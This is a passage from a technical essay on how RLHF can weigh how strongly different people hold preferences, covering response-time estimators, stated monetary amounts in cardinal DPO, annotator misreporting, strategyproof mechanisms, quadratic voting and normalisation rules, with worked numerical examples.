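Calculating the weights requires knowing the boundary, which nobody observes. Echenique and colleagues assume that everyone has the same boundary and estimate it from the fastest answers. Drift has little effect in so short a time, so the evidence must reach the boundary mainly through random noise. How often very fast answers occur therefore depends mainly on how far away the boundary is, and hardly at all on what people prefer.

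To measure this, they average e^(−λt) over all the times. When λ is large, slow answers contribute practically nothing to this average, which they call L(λ). As λ grows,

−log L(λ) / √(2λ)

approaches a, whatever mixture of drifts the population has. The approach is slow, with an error proportional to 1/√λ. Comparing two values of λ cancels the largest part of the error:

[log L(λ) − log L(4λ)] / √(2λ)

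The remaining error in this version shrinks in proportion to 1/λ. With more labels, the developer can use only a slightly larger λ, because very fast answers are so rare. In the experiments λ is (log n)^1.5, where n is the number of labels, so it rises from 18 at a thousand labels to 51 at a million.

If the true boundary in the 70/30 population is 1, the first formula centres on 0.75 with a thousand labels and 0.83 with a million. The second centres on 0.96 and 0.98, so the correction removes most of the error. But these rates apply only to the systematic error in the boundary. Echenique and colleagues prove that the estimate of the average drift converges to the true value, but not how quickly.

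### How the estimator did in tests

In the simplest simulation, people chose between two options, and the true average drift was 0.25. The response-time estimate kept improving from a thousand labels up to a million, and it was only slightly less accurate when the boundary had to be estimated than when it was known. The Bradley-Terry estimate, which was given the true boundary, stopped improving at a modest fixed error. In one version, with drifts spread evenly between −0.25 and 0.75, it settles at about 0.22 instead of 0.25. This simulation is fair support for the theory, but it doesn't include a majority with mild preferences outvoting a minority with more at stake. Simulations with four features and up to ten million labels gave similar results.

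The test on human choices used the 2019 data in which people chose between a smaller sum today and ten dollars later. The researchers pooled 13,793 choices from 98 people and removed the names. They compared the response-time and Bradley-Terry estimates from the pooled data with the average of 98 separate Bradley-Terry fits, one per person. With 5,000 pooled choices, the direction of the response-time estimate was within 4° of that average, and the Bradley-Terry estimate was 6° to 7° away.

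Both are close to the yardstick, so the pool was not badly distorted to begin with. The yardstick also comes from choice frequencies, which depend on both how strongly people prefer an option and how carefully they choose, so agreement with it can't confirm that response times measure how much different people care. The test does show that response times in a real experiment contained usable information about the average direction of people's preferences.

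### If the minority is more cautious

The shared boundary is the assumption that carries the most weight. In an appendix, Echenique and colleagues prove that if boundaries differ, their estimate tends towards the lowest boundary in the pool. To see what this does to the average, keep the seventy's drift at 0.5 and their boundary at 1, keep the thirty's drift at −3, and change only the thirty's boundary. With unlimited data the results are:

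| The thirty's boundary | Boundary the method uses | Estimated average drift | True average drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.86 | −0.55 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.55 | −0.55 |
| 1.5 | 1 | −0.09 | −0.55 |
| 2 | 1 | +0.11 | −0.55 |

If the thirty are twice as cautious as the seventy, their answers take twice as long, so the method estimates their drift as 0.8 instead of 3, and A wins. The verdict switches to A once their boundary is about 1.7 times as high as the seventy's. If having more at stake makes people that much more cautious, the method gives too little weight to the people it was meant to help.

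A hasty minority causes the opposite error. If the thirty have a boundary of 0.5, the method estimates the seventy's drift as 0.06 instead of 0.5, because their answers look so slow. B still wins in the 70/30 case, which is correct. But with a 90/10 split, the true average is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 3 = +0.15, which favours A, while the estimate is −0.25, which favours B.

A few careless annotators can similarly distort the estimates for everybody. Suppose everyone in the 70/30 population has a boundary of 1 except for a handful of careless people at 0.5. With enough data, the method applies the handful's boundary to the whole pool, however few they are. It then estimates a drift of 0.06 for the seventy and 0.52 for the thirty, so the thirty seem to care nine times as much as the seventy instead of six times.

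Echenique and colleagues acknowledge that differences in caution can cause error. The error is small if people's boundaries are similar. If the boundaries vary with something the developer records, such as the type of task or the interface, they can be estimated separately for each group. Neither helps when caution is correlated with the preference itself.

Reading time must also be removed before the method can work, because it leaves no very fast responses. If reading adds 1 to every response time in the 70/30 population, the two-λ formula estimates a boundary of about 10 from a thousand labels when the true value is 1, and more data makes the estimate worse. A version with three values of λ cancels the added time and also estimates it, but only if that time is the same for every label. For long answers, the suggested approach is to add a feature that captures how hard they are to compare.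 This treats difficulty as a change in the drift, so it doesn't remove the extra minutes of reading.

### People the model has never met

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, use response times for a related purpose. They want one model that can use a few comparisons from a new person to predict that person's other choices without retraining. Language models can often learn a task from a few examples in this way.

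Their theory covers a very simple one-layer version of the transformer, the architecture behind language models. The model multiplies each example's feature difference by its label, +1 or −1, takes the average and applies a fixed matrix learned in training. In the simplest case, there is one feature and it always differs by 1. Someone with Δ = 1 then has an average label of 0.46, and someone with Δ = 6 has an average label of 0.995. If the learned multiplier correctly turns 0.46 into 1, it turns 0.995 into 2.15 instead of 6. The model therefore predicts that the second person will pick their favourite 90% of the time, when the true rate is 99.75%, and more examples don't correct the error.

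In the Bradley-Terry model, an average label of 0.995 identifies a Δ of 6, and a nonlinear function could recover it, so Sun and colleagues go too far in calling this problem a fundamental limit of binary labels. Their proof concerns a fixed linear step that has to invert the nonlinear relation between utility gap and average label for everyone at once. Response times help because the mean choice divided by the mean time is proportional to the utility gap, so the same matrix works for anybody, including people unlike those in the training data.

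The proof assumes many annotators with identical preferences and the same known boundary. The developer averages their choices and their response times, then divides one average by the other. If the developer treated the 70/30 population as one type, this calculation would produce the misleading +0.03 again. The method therefore assumes that someone has already sorted the annotators by preference, which an anonymous dataset doesn't allow.

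The experiments also used GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It predicted simulated choices and then real choices from 42 people, each of whom had made between 60 and 200 choices between two pairs of foods, knowing they would receive one food from the chosen pair at random. The accuracy for the food data is with 16 examples per prediction:

| Test | Choices only | With response times |
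|---|---|---|
| Simulated, familiar types | 92.5% | 90.5% |
| Simulated, new type | 69.4% | 87.5% |
| Food, familiar people | 67.5% | 71.0% |
| Food, new people | 63.1% | 70.5% |

With four examples, the gain for new people was only 2.4 percentage points. The food result is encouraging because it comes from real decisions, and the new people were grouped together without evidence that they shared tastes. But the score measures only whether the model predicted the right choice, not whether it estimated the strength of the preference correctly.

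### Averages without a formula for time

All these methods rely on the drift-diffusion model to convert response times into preference strengths. *Time is Knowledge* (Benkert, Liu and Netzer, 2024) examines what a developer can infer by assuming only that people answer faster when their preference is stronger. Under this assumption, the share of people who pick A within a given time is the share who prefer A by more than some unknown amount. Choices and times together reveal the whole distribution of preferences, except for the spacing between the amounts. The paper counts a claim about the population as detected only if it is true for every spacing that the assumptions allow.

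Neither verdict passes this test in the 70/30 conflict. Leaving out random error, the same order of speeds fits gaps of 6 for B's supporters and 1 for A's, which put B ahead, and gaps of 2 and 1, which put A ahead. Any order of speeds also fits gaps that are nearly equal, and those always give the majority's verdict. Without a formula for converting times into gaps, we can therefore use response times to confirm the majority's verdict but never to reverse it. When the estimator of Echenique and colleagues puts B ahead, that result depends on the drift-diffusion formula.

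Comparing two groups is sometimes easier. Liu and Netzer (2023) do this in *Happy Times* to answer Bond and Lang's objection that comparisons of average happiness depend on an arbitrary spacing of happiness levels. In a survey that offers only "rather happy" and "rather unhappy", a group's balance at a given time limit is the share of the group that has answered "happy" by then minus the share that has answered "unhappy". If the rich have at least as high a balance as the poor at every time limit, their average happiness is at least as high, whatever the shape of the two distributions. This assumes that both groups switch from "unhappy" to "happy" at the same level of happiness, and that response speed depends on distance from that level in the same way for both groups and both answers.

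Liu and Netzer tested the idea in 2022 on 8,007 people recruited through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. The survey asked seven questions about happiness, satisfaction with work and social life, trust, politics, patience and risk. Each had a follow-up, such as whether "rather happy" meant very or moderately happy. In all 28 comparisons, people who gave the more extreme answer to the follow-up had answered the first question faster on average. The difference was significant at the 1% level in 25 of them.

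That is good evidence that speed reflects strength of feeling in surveys too, but it is a very weak measure of any one person's feeling. In the Liu and Netzer appendix, whether someone gave the more extreme answer explains only about 0.5% of the variation in response times. Averaging over thousands of people can reveal an effect this small, but Echenique and colleagues' method bases its weights on individual times and treats each one as accurate.

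With two answer categories, the method ranked the averages with high confidence in every comparison of demographic groups for risk, work and social life. For patience it often couldn't, and the questions about overall happiness, trust and politics gave mixed results. With three categories it detected nothing. People in the middle category answer quickly when they are far from both of its edges, so their response times don't show which edge is nearer.

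Liu and Netzer also adjust for people who are slow in general. They divide each person's response time by the time that person took to state their marital status, a question that leaves little room for strong or weak feelings. An annotation project could do something similar with a comparison in which one answer is obvious nonsense. It would need to link two response times from the same sitting, but could do so without recording the annotator's name.

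Dividing each person's response times by their time on an easy question could correct part of the error from unequal caution. In the drift-diffusion model, doubling the boundary roughly doubles the time an easy choice takes. If the thirty are twice as cautious and the developer therefore halves their times, the estimated average moves from +0.11 to about −0.40, and B leads again. The correction is incomplete because doubling the boundary quadruples the time an undecided person takes, so halving the times corrects hard choices too little.

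## What happens when people state intensity in money or from a budget?

A developer can infer intensities from choices and response times only by using a formula for how people decide. Asking people for a number, such as the most they would pay to get the answer they prefer, avoids the formula. If a dollar is worth one unit of utility to everybody and everyone in the 70/30 population answers honestly, the seventy offer $1 each for A and the thirty offer $6 each for B. The totals are $70 and $180, so B wins after one question per person. Amounts can also distinguish a trivial spelling error from a dangerous dose, which choice frequencies and response times tend to confuse.

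### Two prompts and one evaluator

Whitfill and Slocum turned to money because they had proved that no method trained only on ordinal labels finds the preferred model in every case. In their proof, two language models differ on only two prompts, with model 1 better on the first and model 2 better on the second. Two possible developers agree on the better answer to each prompt, but one cares more about the first prompt and prefers model 1 overall, while the other cares more about the second and prefers model 2. Their labels are identical, so a training method must return the same model to both, and that model is the wrong one for one of them.

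More labels of this kind don't help, because the two developers would agree on all of them. The proof works even if annotators rank gambles between answers to the same prompt. Such gambles reveal the relative sizes of the gaps within a prompt, but not how much one prompt matters compared with another. (The proof assumes error-free labels, so it doesn't rule out methods that infer intensity from people's slips.)

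The theorem therefore concerns one person's trade-offs across prompts, and a developer who recovered those would still have to weigh the seventy against the thirty.

Training does make such trade-offs. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 held-out pairs through a run of direct preference optimisation (DPO). The average loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the pairs rose, which means the model shifted towards the worse answer relative to the better one.

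Whitfill and Slocum's remedy is to treat the amount an annotator would pay for an improvement as a measurement of the reward gap and fit the reward to it by squared error, as the regression loss does with grades. A second theorem shows that if the data cover every prompt and every pair of answers, maximising the fitted reward always selects the preferred model. The proof assumes that utility is linear in money, so an improvement worth $5 is five times as good as one worth $1. They also use the squared error in DPO and call the result cardinal DPO (CDPO).

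### Prices for 25,000 improvements

The dataset contains over 25,000 judgments on pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena and an older Anthropic collection. Five annotators, undergraduates and freelancers, marked the better answer and entered the most they would happily spend to get it instead of the worse one. For some items, they rated the improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1. They reported that this took 6% to 10% longer than only picking the better answer.

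In one pair with a high amount, 6.34, the prompt asked for common data structures and the worse answer was a spreadsheet error message. In a pair with a low amount, 0.13, both answers explained the term "nuclear family" accurately, but one was more formal and informative. These amounts look sensible, but two examples are too few to show how reliable the rest are. Only one annotator judged each pair in the training data, and agreement on a small separate set was about 67%. Annotators also earned bonuses for agreeing with one another, which gave them a reason to guess what others would say.

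Most of the questions came from strangers, so an amount shows how important the annotator thinks an improvement is, which may differ from what it is worth to the person who asked.

Whitfill and Slocum trained one model on the amounts with CDPO and another on the picks alone with DPO. On held-out pairs, the CDPO model's reward gaps predicted the stated amounts with a 55.92% lower mean squared error than the DPO model's. Much of this improvement is expected, because CDPO minimises that error and DPO doesn't use the amounts. Even a model trained on random amounts would learn how large a typical amount is.

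Squared error also penalises a wrong scale heavily. A model whose gaps were twice the stated amounts would have every relative intensity right, but it would have the same error as a model that predicted no difference for any pair. Whitfill and Slocum gave the amounts the same overall spread as Bradley-Terry rewards, which should reduce this problem. A correlation between predicted and stated amounts would have been a clearer test.

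### Did the amounts produce better models?

In the first of three experiments, two models differed on only three prompts, so annotators could say which model they preferred overall. CDPO and DPO each used the labels on those prompts to decide which model should get more weight in a mixture. CDPO gave more weight to the preferred model in 90.27% of 401 cases, and DPO did so in 83.29%. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, CDPO was right 91.67% of the time and DPO 33.33%. These figures add up to more than 100% because either choice counted as right when the annotator was indifferent. That implies 12 cases of indifference, and CDPO was right in 32 of the other 36.

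This is the most direct evidence that stated amounts help, and it comes from human judgments. But the choice was between two models that differed on three prompts, and annotators who had just priced the three improvements may have added up the prices to reach an overall verdict. Whitfill and Slocum also say they piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded the one with promising results, so the size of the advantage may be partly due to luck.

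The second experiment used simulated preferences. An existing reward model scored pairs of answers, and CDPO learned from the score gaps while DPO learned only which score was higher. Starting from Mistral-7B, a small open language model, CDPO reached a 50% higher average score than DPO. Its score after 2,000 training steps was already higher than DPO's after 14,000. The two did about equally well on pairs with small gaps, and CDPO's advantage came from pairs with larger gaps. The experiment shows what perfect intensity labels could achieve, but the amounts people state contain errors, and the simulated amounts came from the same kind of reward model that graded the results.

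The third experiment combined human amounts with ordinary training:

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks the preferred answer higher | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
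| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, an automated test | 3.8% | 5.9% |

CDPO does better where more is at stake and worse on style, as one would expect if people pay little for style. Whitfill and Slocum describe DPO's effort on style as wasted, though it wouldn't be for someone who cares about style. The bigger problem is that both methods rank the preferred answer higher only about half the time, no better than chance. The scores also depend heavily on the KL penalty used in training. With a penalty a tenth as strong, CDPO reached 65.0% on the first measure and DPO 50.0%, while with one 2.5 times as strong, both fell to 34.0%. CDPO led on the amount-weighted measure each time, but the table gives no margins of error.

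### Nobody paid

No money changed hands in this work. Economists call the gap between what people say they would pay and what they do pay hypothetical bias. Whitfill and Slocum defend unpaid answers by citing *A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005), which collected 83 comparisons from 28 studies. The median ratio of stated to actual amounts was 1.35, but some ratios were far higher. A larger analysis, *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, used 462 observations from 87 studies and estimated that people overstate by a factor of two. Researchers try to reduce the bias by warning respondents about it beforehand ("cheap talk") or by adjusting for how certain respondents are of their answers.

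If everybody overstated every amount by the same factor, it would do no harm, because the ratios between amounts would stay the same. Whitfill and Slocum divide each annotator's amounts by their standard deviation, which also removes any constant factor by which that person overstates. Uneven overstatement can do harm. In the 70/30 population, A wins if the seventy overstate by a factor of more than 2.57 while the thirty are accurate. This threshold is higher than both meta-analytic figures, but not higher than the extreme cases.

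Assuming that utility is linear in money is reasonable for small sums. It is less reasonable for something as serious as a fatal medical error, because people can't pay more than they have. Adding amounts across people also assumes that a dollar is worth the same to rich and poor people.

### Why free claims grow

Whitfill and Slocum's annotators had little to gain from lying, because they worked for an hourly wage and had no obvious stake in the trained model. Users who care about a chatbot's answers can gain by exaggerating. Suppose Dana prefers A by 1, Eli prefers B by 6, and a developer picks the answer with the higher stated total. If both are honest, B wins. If Dana claims 7, A wins, so she gains 1 and Eli loses 6. Eli can respond by claiming 8, and they can keep raising their claims until both reach the maximum the form accepts. If everyone in the 70/30 population claims the maximum,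 A wins by 70 to 30, as it would if the developer ignored intensity and counted heads.

People can also exaggerate through ordinary choices, by picking their preferred option more consistently. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, under pooled RLHF with Bradley-Terry choices, a person always gains by choosing as if all their preferences were stronger, and gains more the more they exaggerate. If the seventy who prefer A picked it every time instead of 73% of the time, A's win rate would rise from 51.2% to 70.1%. The thirty who prefer B could do little to offset this, because they already pick B 99.75% of the time. Exaggeration therefore helps people with mild preferences most.

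An and Du point out that the Borda count implicit in RLHF gives annotators further reasons to misreport. Everybody finds C, the clumsier version of B, worse than B by 1. With honest labels, B comes first of the three. If half of the seventy always pick C over B, B's average win rate falls from 60.9% to 48.1% and A wins with 56.6%. If all seventy do, C wins with 58.1%, the worst result for the people who lied.

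Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study a developer who estimates each annotator's preferences separately and maximises the total. In their example, the first annotator values answer a at 0.5 and answer b at 0.75, while the second values them at 0.5 and 0. Answer a wins by 1.0 to 0.75. Answer a has a feature that the second annotator likes and the first doesn't care about. If the first annotator labels as if she disliked that feature, her estimated value for answer a drops to 0, and answer b wins by 0.75 to 0.5. She gains 0.25 and the second annotator loses 0.5.

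The damage can be far greater. Suppose ten annotators value only the first of two answers, at 1 each, and an eleventh values only the second, at 0.01. The eleventh can make the second answer win by claiming a value slightly above 10 for one of its features that nobody really cares about. The total utility then falls from 10 to 0.01. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove in this way that a single dishonest annotator can make the result almost arbitrarily bad if the method accepts claims strong enough to outweigh everyone else's.

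### The price of honesty

A method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, every strategyproof method sometimes achieves only 1/k of the best possible total, where k is the number of annotators. Their proof uses the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which states that a strategyproof voting rule with at least three possible winners always picks the favorite of one fixed voter. Suppose this voter values one answer at 1 and another at 0.99, while everybody else values the first at almost nothing and the second at 1. The rule picks the first answer, for a total of about 1, although the second would have given almost k. Kleine Buening and colleagues also extend the bound to methods that use chance.

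When there are only two answers, a majority vote is strategyproof but ignores intensity. Without payments, every other strategyproof rule must also ignore it. This follows from a lemma that Wojtowicz and colleagues adapt from earlier work on voting. A strategyproof method in effect offers each person a menu of results that depends only on other people's reports, then delivers that person's favourite. If the menu lists different chances of getting B, someone who prefers B by 0.6 and someone who prefers it by 6 both favour the highest chance.

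One such rule is a random dictatorship, which answers each question the way a randomly chosen person would. In the 70/30 population, it gives A 70% of the time and produces 0.77 fewer units of utility per person than always giving B. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this rule can lose almost all the achievable utility when a small group cares strongly and a large majority slightly prefers the opposite.

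Kleine Buening and colleagues propose taking the median of annotators' preferences on each feature instead of the average. This makes the method hard to manipulate, because someone above the median can't raise it by claiming more. If a model's features can vary independently, the possible gain from lying shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons per annotator. They claim that the result approaches the utilitarian optimum as annotators and data increase, but their proof treats the median and the average as converging, which requires preferences to be roughly symmetric. In the 70/30 population, the median stays at +1 however many people take part, while the average is −1.1, so the method picks A when the average favors B.

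Payments let intensity count again. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, each person pays the loss that their report causes to others. Eli's honest report changes the result from A to B. Dana loses 1, so he pays 1 for an improvement worth 6 to him. If Dana claims 7, she gets A but pays Eli's loss of 6 for an improvement worth 1 to her, which leaves her 5 worse off than if she had been honest. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) applies the idea to allocating resources among people who give comparisons instead of exact values. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical.

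A scheme can also reward honesty over time. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) studies workers who give feedback in many rounds, with a weighting meant to give honest workers more long-term influence or payment than dishonest ones. Any such scheme must recognise honest feedback, which is easier when workers report facts than when they report how strongly they prefer something.

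### What a quadratic budget does

A budget replaces money with a limited supply of credits, so stating a strong preference on one question leaves fewer credits for the others. Whitfill and Slocum's annotators apparently had no such limit. The opening figure of their paper describes amounts drawn from a fixed budget, but the instructions in the appendix don't mention one, and the paper lists fixed budgets as future work. Without a limit, someone can offer $5 for each of 5,000 improvements, or $25,000 in total, without having to choose between them.

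The price of a vote determines what a developer can learn from how people spend a budget. Suppose a person has 100 credits and cares about two issues with intensities of 3 and 4. If each vote costs one credit and adds equally to the chance of success, the person's best plan is to put all 100 votes on the second issue. The developer then learns only which issue matters more to them.

Under quadratic voting, v votes on an issue cost v² credits. The best plan is then to cast votes in proportion to intensity:

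votes on an issue = 10 · Δ / √(sum of Δ² over all issues)

That gives 6 votes on the first issue and 8 on the second, which cost 36 + 64 = 100 credits and are worth 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 = 50 to the voter. If the voter claimed to care only about the second issue, they would get 10 votes there, worth 40. Exaggerating no longer helps the voter, because each additional vote on an issue costs more than the last and uses credits that could have bought votes on the other issue.

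The credits a person spends on an issue show how much they care about it only if an extra vote is equally useful on every issue. Someone who expects to win on one issue anyway will save credits for another, and will then seem not to care about the first.

### Quadratic voting in a survey

Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024), in *Who cares?*, tested whether such votes predict what people do. In October 2018 they surveyed 3,551 people, chosen to represent the US population, about ten policies such as gun control and a border wall. They randomly assigned each person to one of three formats:

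- A Likert scale with seven levels, from strong opposition to strong support.
- The same scale plus a question about how important the issue was to the respondent, with the two answers multiplied together. They call this Likert+.
- Quadratic voting, with 100 credits for the ten issues.

Afterwards, respondents could promise part of a possible $100 lottery prize to a group campaigning for or against gun control or immigration. Four months later, 1,569 of them could write to the Senate about bills on abortion and the minimum wage. They could also change a gift to a stranger after learning which causes that person had supported.

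Stronger answers predicted more action in all three formats. For donations, the relationship was significantly steeper with quadratic votes than with Likert answers. For the four later outcomes, it was at least twice as steep, but the estimates were less precise. Likert+ improved on the Likert scale by at most 50%, and the difference was not statistically significant for any outcome. In the smaller second wave, quadratic voting and Likert+ could not be statistically distinguished.

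These slopes compare people at opposite ends of a scale, and fewer people reach the ends with quadratic voting. That alone can make a slope steeper, since halving everyone's distance from the middle would double the slope without adding any information. The answers on equal pay are more persuasive. Nearly everyone strongly supported it on the Likert scale, so those answers barely distinguished people who had a stake in it from those who didn't. With quadratic voting, the share of women rose steadily with the number of votes in favour.

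The quadratic format took more effort, and respondents had to watch a 90-second explanation. About 6% dropped out, compared with 1% in the other formats. Cavaillé and colleagues also warn that a tight budget may force people to cut votes at random, and that two people who each cast three votes may not care equally. The votes had no consequences, so the survey tested whether a budget helps people express their priorities, not whether it stops people with a stake in the outcome from exaggerating.

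A budget spread across prompts suits Whitfill and Slocum's problem, which needs only a single evaluator's relative intensities. The 70/30 conflict is harder. Suppose the choice between A and B is one of ten questions, and everyone has an intensity of 1 on the other nine. Each of the seventy casts 3.2 votes for A and each of the thirty casts 8.9 for B, so B wins by 268 to 221. Each of the thirty counts for 2.8 times as much as each of the seventy, instead of six times, because nine other questions are too few to establish how unusual an intensity of 6 is. With ninety-nine others, the ratio would be 5.2. But if the thirty have an intensity of 6 on all ten questions, they spread their credits evenly, just like the seventy, and A wins by 221 to 95.

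## Can one person's intensity be added to another's?

A quadratic voting budget builds in one answer to this question, since someone who cares six times as much about everything gets no extra credits. Anyone who adds up intensities from different people has to make a choice of this kind, because even perfect knowledge of each person's preference gaps doesn't determine how one person's unit of intensity compares with another's.

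### A scale is a hidden weight

Suppose a developer trains a separate reward model for each group of annotators and adds the scores with a weight w for each group. Each group's scores also have an arbitrary unit, which acts as a second weight, a, in the total for A minus B:

total = Σ w · a · Δ

The weight w and scale a affect the total only through their product, w·a. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the 70/30 population has a total of 0.7 − 0.3 × 6 = −1.1, so A loses. If the minority's reward model has gaps a third as large, the total is 0.7 − 0.3 × 2 = +0.1 and A wins. Cutting the minority's weight from 0.3 to 0.1 would have the same effect, but people would probably dispute that change.

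Engineers face the same problem when a reward has several components. In *Two is better than one* (2026), a language model learns from both the agreement among its answers and its own certainty. When the researchers added the two signals, certainty had roughly ten times as much influence on training, purely because its numbers were larger. They therefore divide each signal by its own standard deviation. *Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026), which trains agents to plan tasks on mobile phones, rejects this method because the division changes each component's effective weight and can reverse rankings. These papers combine parts of one reward rather than the preferences of different people, but adding people's intensities involves the same arithmetic.

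*APPA* (2026) trains one language model on feedback from several groups of people, keeps every group's reward between 0 and 1, and gives more weight to groups that training has served badly so far. The limits of 0 and 1 also act as a weight, since they cap how much any group can gain or lose on a single answer. Finding the worst-served group requires comparing reward levels, so the groups' rewards need a common zero as well as a common unit.

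### Identical labels, opposite winners

The Bradley-Terry model takes its unit from the randomness in people's choices. Aouad and colleagues, for example, assume that this noise has the same spread for every user and measure utility relative to it. But choices fix only the product βΔ, so the labels from the 70/30 population have a second interpretation. Perhaps the thirty prefer B by 1, no more than the seventy prefer A, but choose six times as precisely. The average difference would then be

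0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 = +0.4

and A should win. Intermediate cases are possible too. B has the higher total only if the thirty are less than 2.57 times as precise as the seventy.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes a common model in which each annotator has their own precision but all annotators share one underlying reward. In that model, people who choose more consistently are better at tracking the reward. The equal-noise assumption instead attributes all extra consistency to intensity. Real annotators probably differ in both precision and intensity.

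Response-time methods also assume that everybody has the same noise, and the method for anonymous labels adds a shared decision boundary. Echenique and colleagues relate their work to a 1977 paper in which Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers traced Arrow's impossibility theorem to the assumption that utilities are ordinal and incomparable. The theorem shows that no rule for combining rankings meets a short list of reasonable conditions. A utilitarian rule becomes possible with some comparability between people. Comparability does require a way to measure intensity, as Echenique and colleagues add, but measuring each person's intensity isn't enough. In their method, one person's drift is comparable with another's because the noise and boundary are the same for everyone.

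### Giving everybody the same spread

A developer who doubts that everyone's choices are equally noisy can normalise, rescaling each person's utilities by a fixed rule before adding them. Equal-range normalisation sets the difference in utility between a person's best and worst outcomes to 1, and economists call the resulting sum relative utilitarianism. Equal-variance normalisation sets the variance of each person's utilities to 1. If utilities are linear in an answer's features, a developer can also give everyone's preference vector the same length. This amounts to equal variance when the features vary independently and by the same amount.

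With only two options, all these rules erase intensity. The distance between A and B is each person's whole range, so a gap of 1 and a gap of 6 both become 1. The average is again +0.4, and A wins because more people prefer it.

Intensity can survive when there is something to compare it with. Suppose a system has to answer ten questions, and each person's utility is the sum of their utilities for the ten answers. The range is then the sum of a person's ten gaps, and the variance over random sets of answers is proportional to the sum of their squares. The table gives the average difference between A and B, in units of the majority's gap:

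| Rule | A and B are the only question | Nine more questions, everybody's Δ is 1 on those | Nine more questions, the thirty's Δ is 6 on all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal noise | −1.1 | −1.1 | −1.1 |
| Equal range | +0.4 | −0.5 | +0.4 |
| Equal variance or length | +0.4 | −0.15 | +0.4 |
| Equal largest gap | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 |

In the middle column, the thirty have an unusual stake in one question. Each of them counts four times as much on that question as a member of the seventy under equal range, and 2.8 times as much under equal variance, so B wins under both rules. Quadratic voting also gives 2.8, because a budget for squared votes is an equal-length rule. In the last column, all three normalisations remove the thirty's greater intensity, as if it were only a habit of expression. This is fair if the thirty are merely excitable, but it removes a real difference in what they stand to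 lose if they depend on the system for everything, as a blind user of a screen reader might.

Another weakness of equal range is that the result depends on answers nobody wants. In the earlier example with two answers, A wins. Now a third answer, D, is added, which the seventy find worse than B by 5 and the thirty find exactly as bad as A. Everybody's range is now 6, so the thirty's gap between A and B is again six times as large as the seventy's, and B wins even though nobody's feelings about A and B have changed.

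One can still defend these rules on the ground that each person deserves an equal say. This defense appeals to political equality, much like the case for one person, one vote, and doesn't depend on people actually having equal ranges or variances.

Whitfill and Slocum give annotators equal variance by dividing each annotator's stated amounts by that annotator's standard deviation. They justify this with a theorem that multiplying a reward by a constant never changes which language model comes out best. But the theorem allows only one constant for the entire reward, and dividing five annotators' amounts by five different numbers changes how much each annotator counts. This probably does little harm for their purpose, because they use the annotators to measure a single developer's preference and need to calibrate their answers. It would matter a great deal if the goal were to add up the annotators'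 own preferences.

They also report that the rescaled amounts, pooled across annotators, form a single peak, and take this as a sign that differences in scale cause no problems. This is weak evidence, because if one annotator cared twice as much as the others about everything, rescaling would remove the difference and the pooled amounts would look the same.

Dividing by a person's own spread also magnifies the views of people who hardly care about anything. Someone whose gaps are all around 0.05 ends up with the same spread as everyone else. *Qwen-Planner-Agent* avoids the corresponding problem with reward components by setting a minimum for the divisor, so that tiny differences stay small. A developer could do the same for annotators, but the minimum would have to be in a unit common to all of them, and the lack of such a unit is the original problem.

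### Heart transplants

Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues had to choose a normalisation explicitly in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026). They asked 26 people from academic communities to compare possible results of the US system for allocating donor hearts. Each result had a value for each of six objectives, including the life years gained per donor, survival on the waiting list and the distance a heart travels. After about 40 comparisons per person, an algorithm had found how each respondent traded off the objectives.

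These comparisons show the direction of a person's preference vector but not its length. Zilberstein and colleagues therefore scale every vector to length 1 and average them. They acknowledge that the aggregation "requires fixing a common normalization". In the main text, they instead report weights scaled so that each person's six weights add up to 1. The average weights were 0.37 for life years gained, 0.28 for waiting-list survival and 0.04 for distance.

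Scaling each person's weights to have length 1 or to add up to 1 gives the same ranking for that person, but the choice can change the average across people, although the paper calls the two conventions equivalent. Suppose half the respondents care only about life years and the other half care equally about all six objectives. One policy is better by 0.1 on life years, and another is better by 0.1 on each of the other five objectives. The first half prefer the life-years policy by 0.1 under both conventions. The second half prefer the other policy by 0.163 if the weights have length 1, but by only 0.067 if they add up to 1. On average, the life-years policy therefore loses under the first convention and wins under the second. Fixing the length favours people who spread their concern over many objectives, while fixing the sum gives everyone the same difference in reward between a policy that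 scores 0 on all six objectives and one that scores 1 on all six.

A policy trained on the averaged preferences achieved 95% of the utility possible with perfect foresight, compared with 66% for a simulation of the current US policy. Both percentages measure utility by the averaged preferences, so they can't show whether the averaging was fair. The averaging gave a respondent who had barely thought about transplants the same weight as one with a relative on the waiting list.

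### An outside thing to measure with

R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa wrote in 1957 that comparing two people's utilities seems to require an "outside thing" that both of them can measure. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, turn this remark into a definition. Under their definition, utilities are comparable if there is a common unit, meaning a way to add t units of something to any situation so that everyone's utility rises by exactly t.

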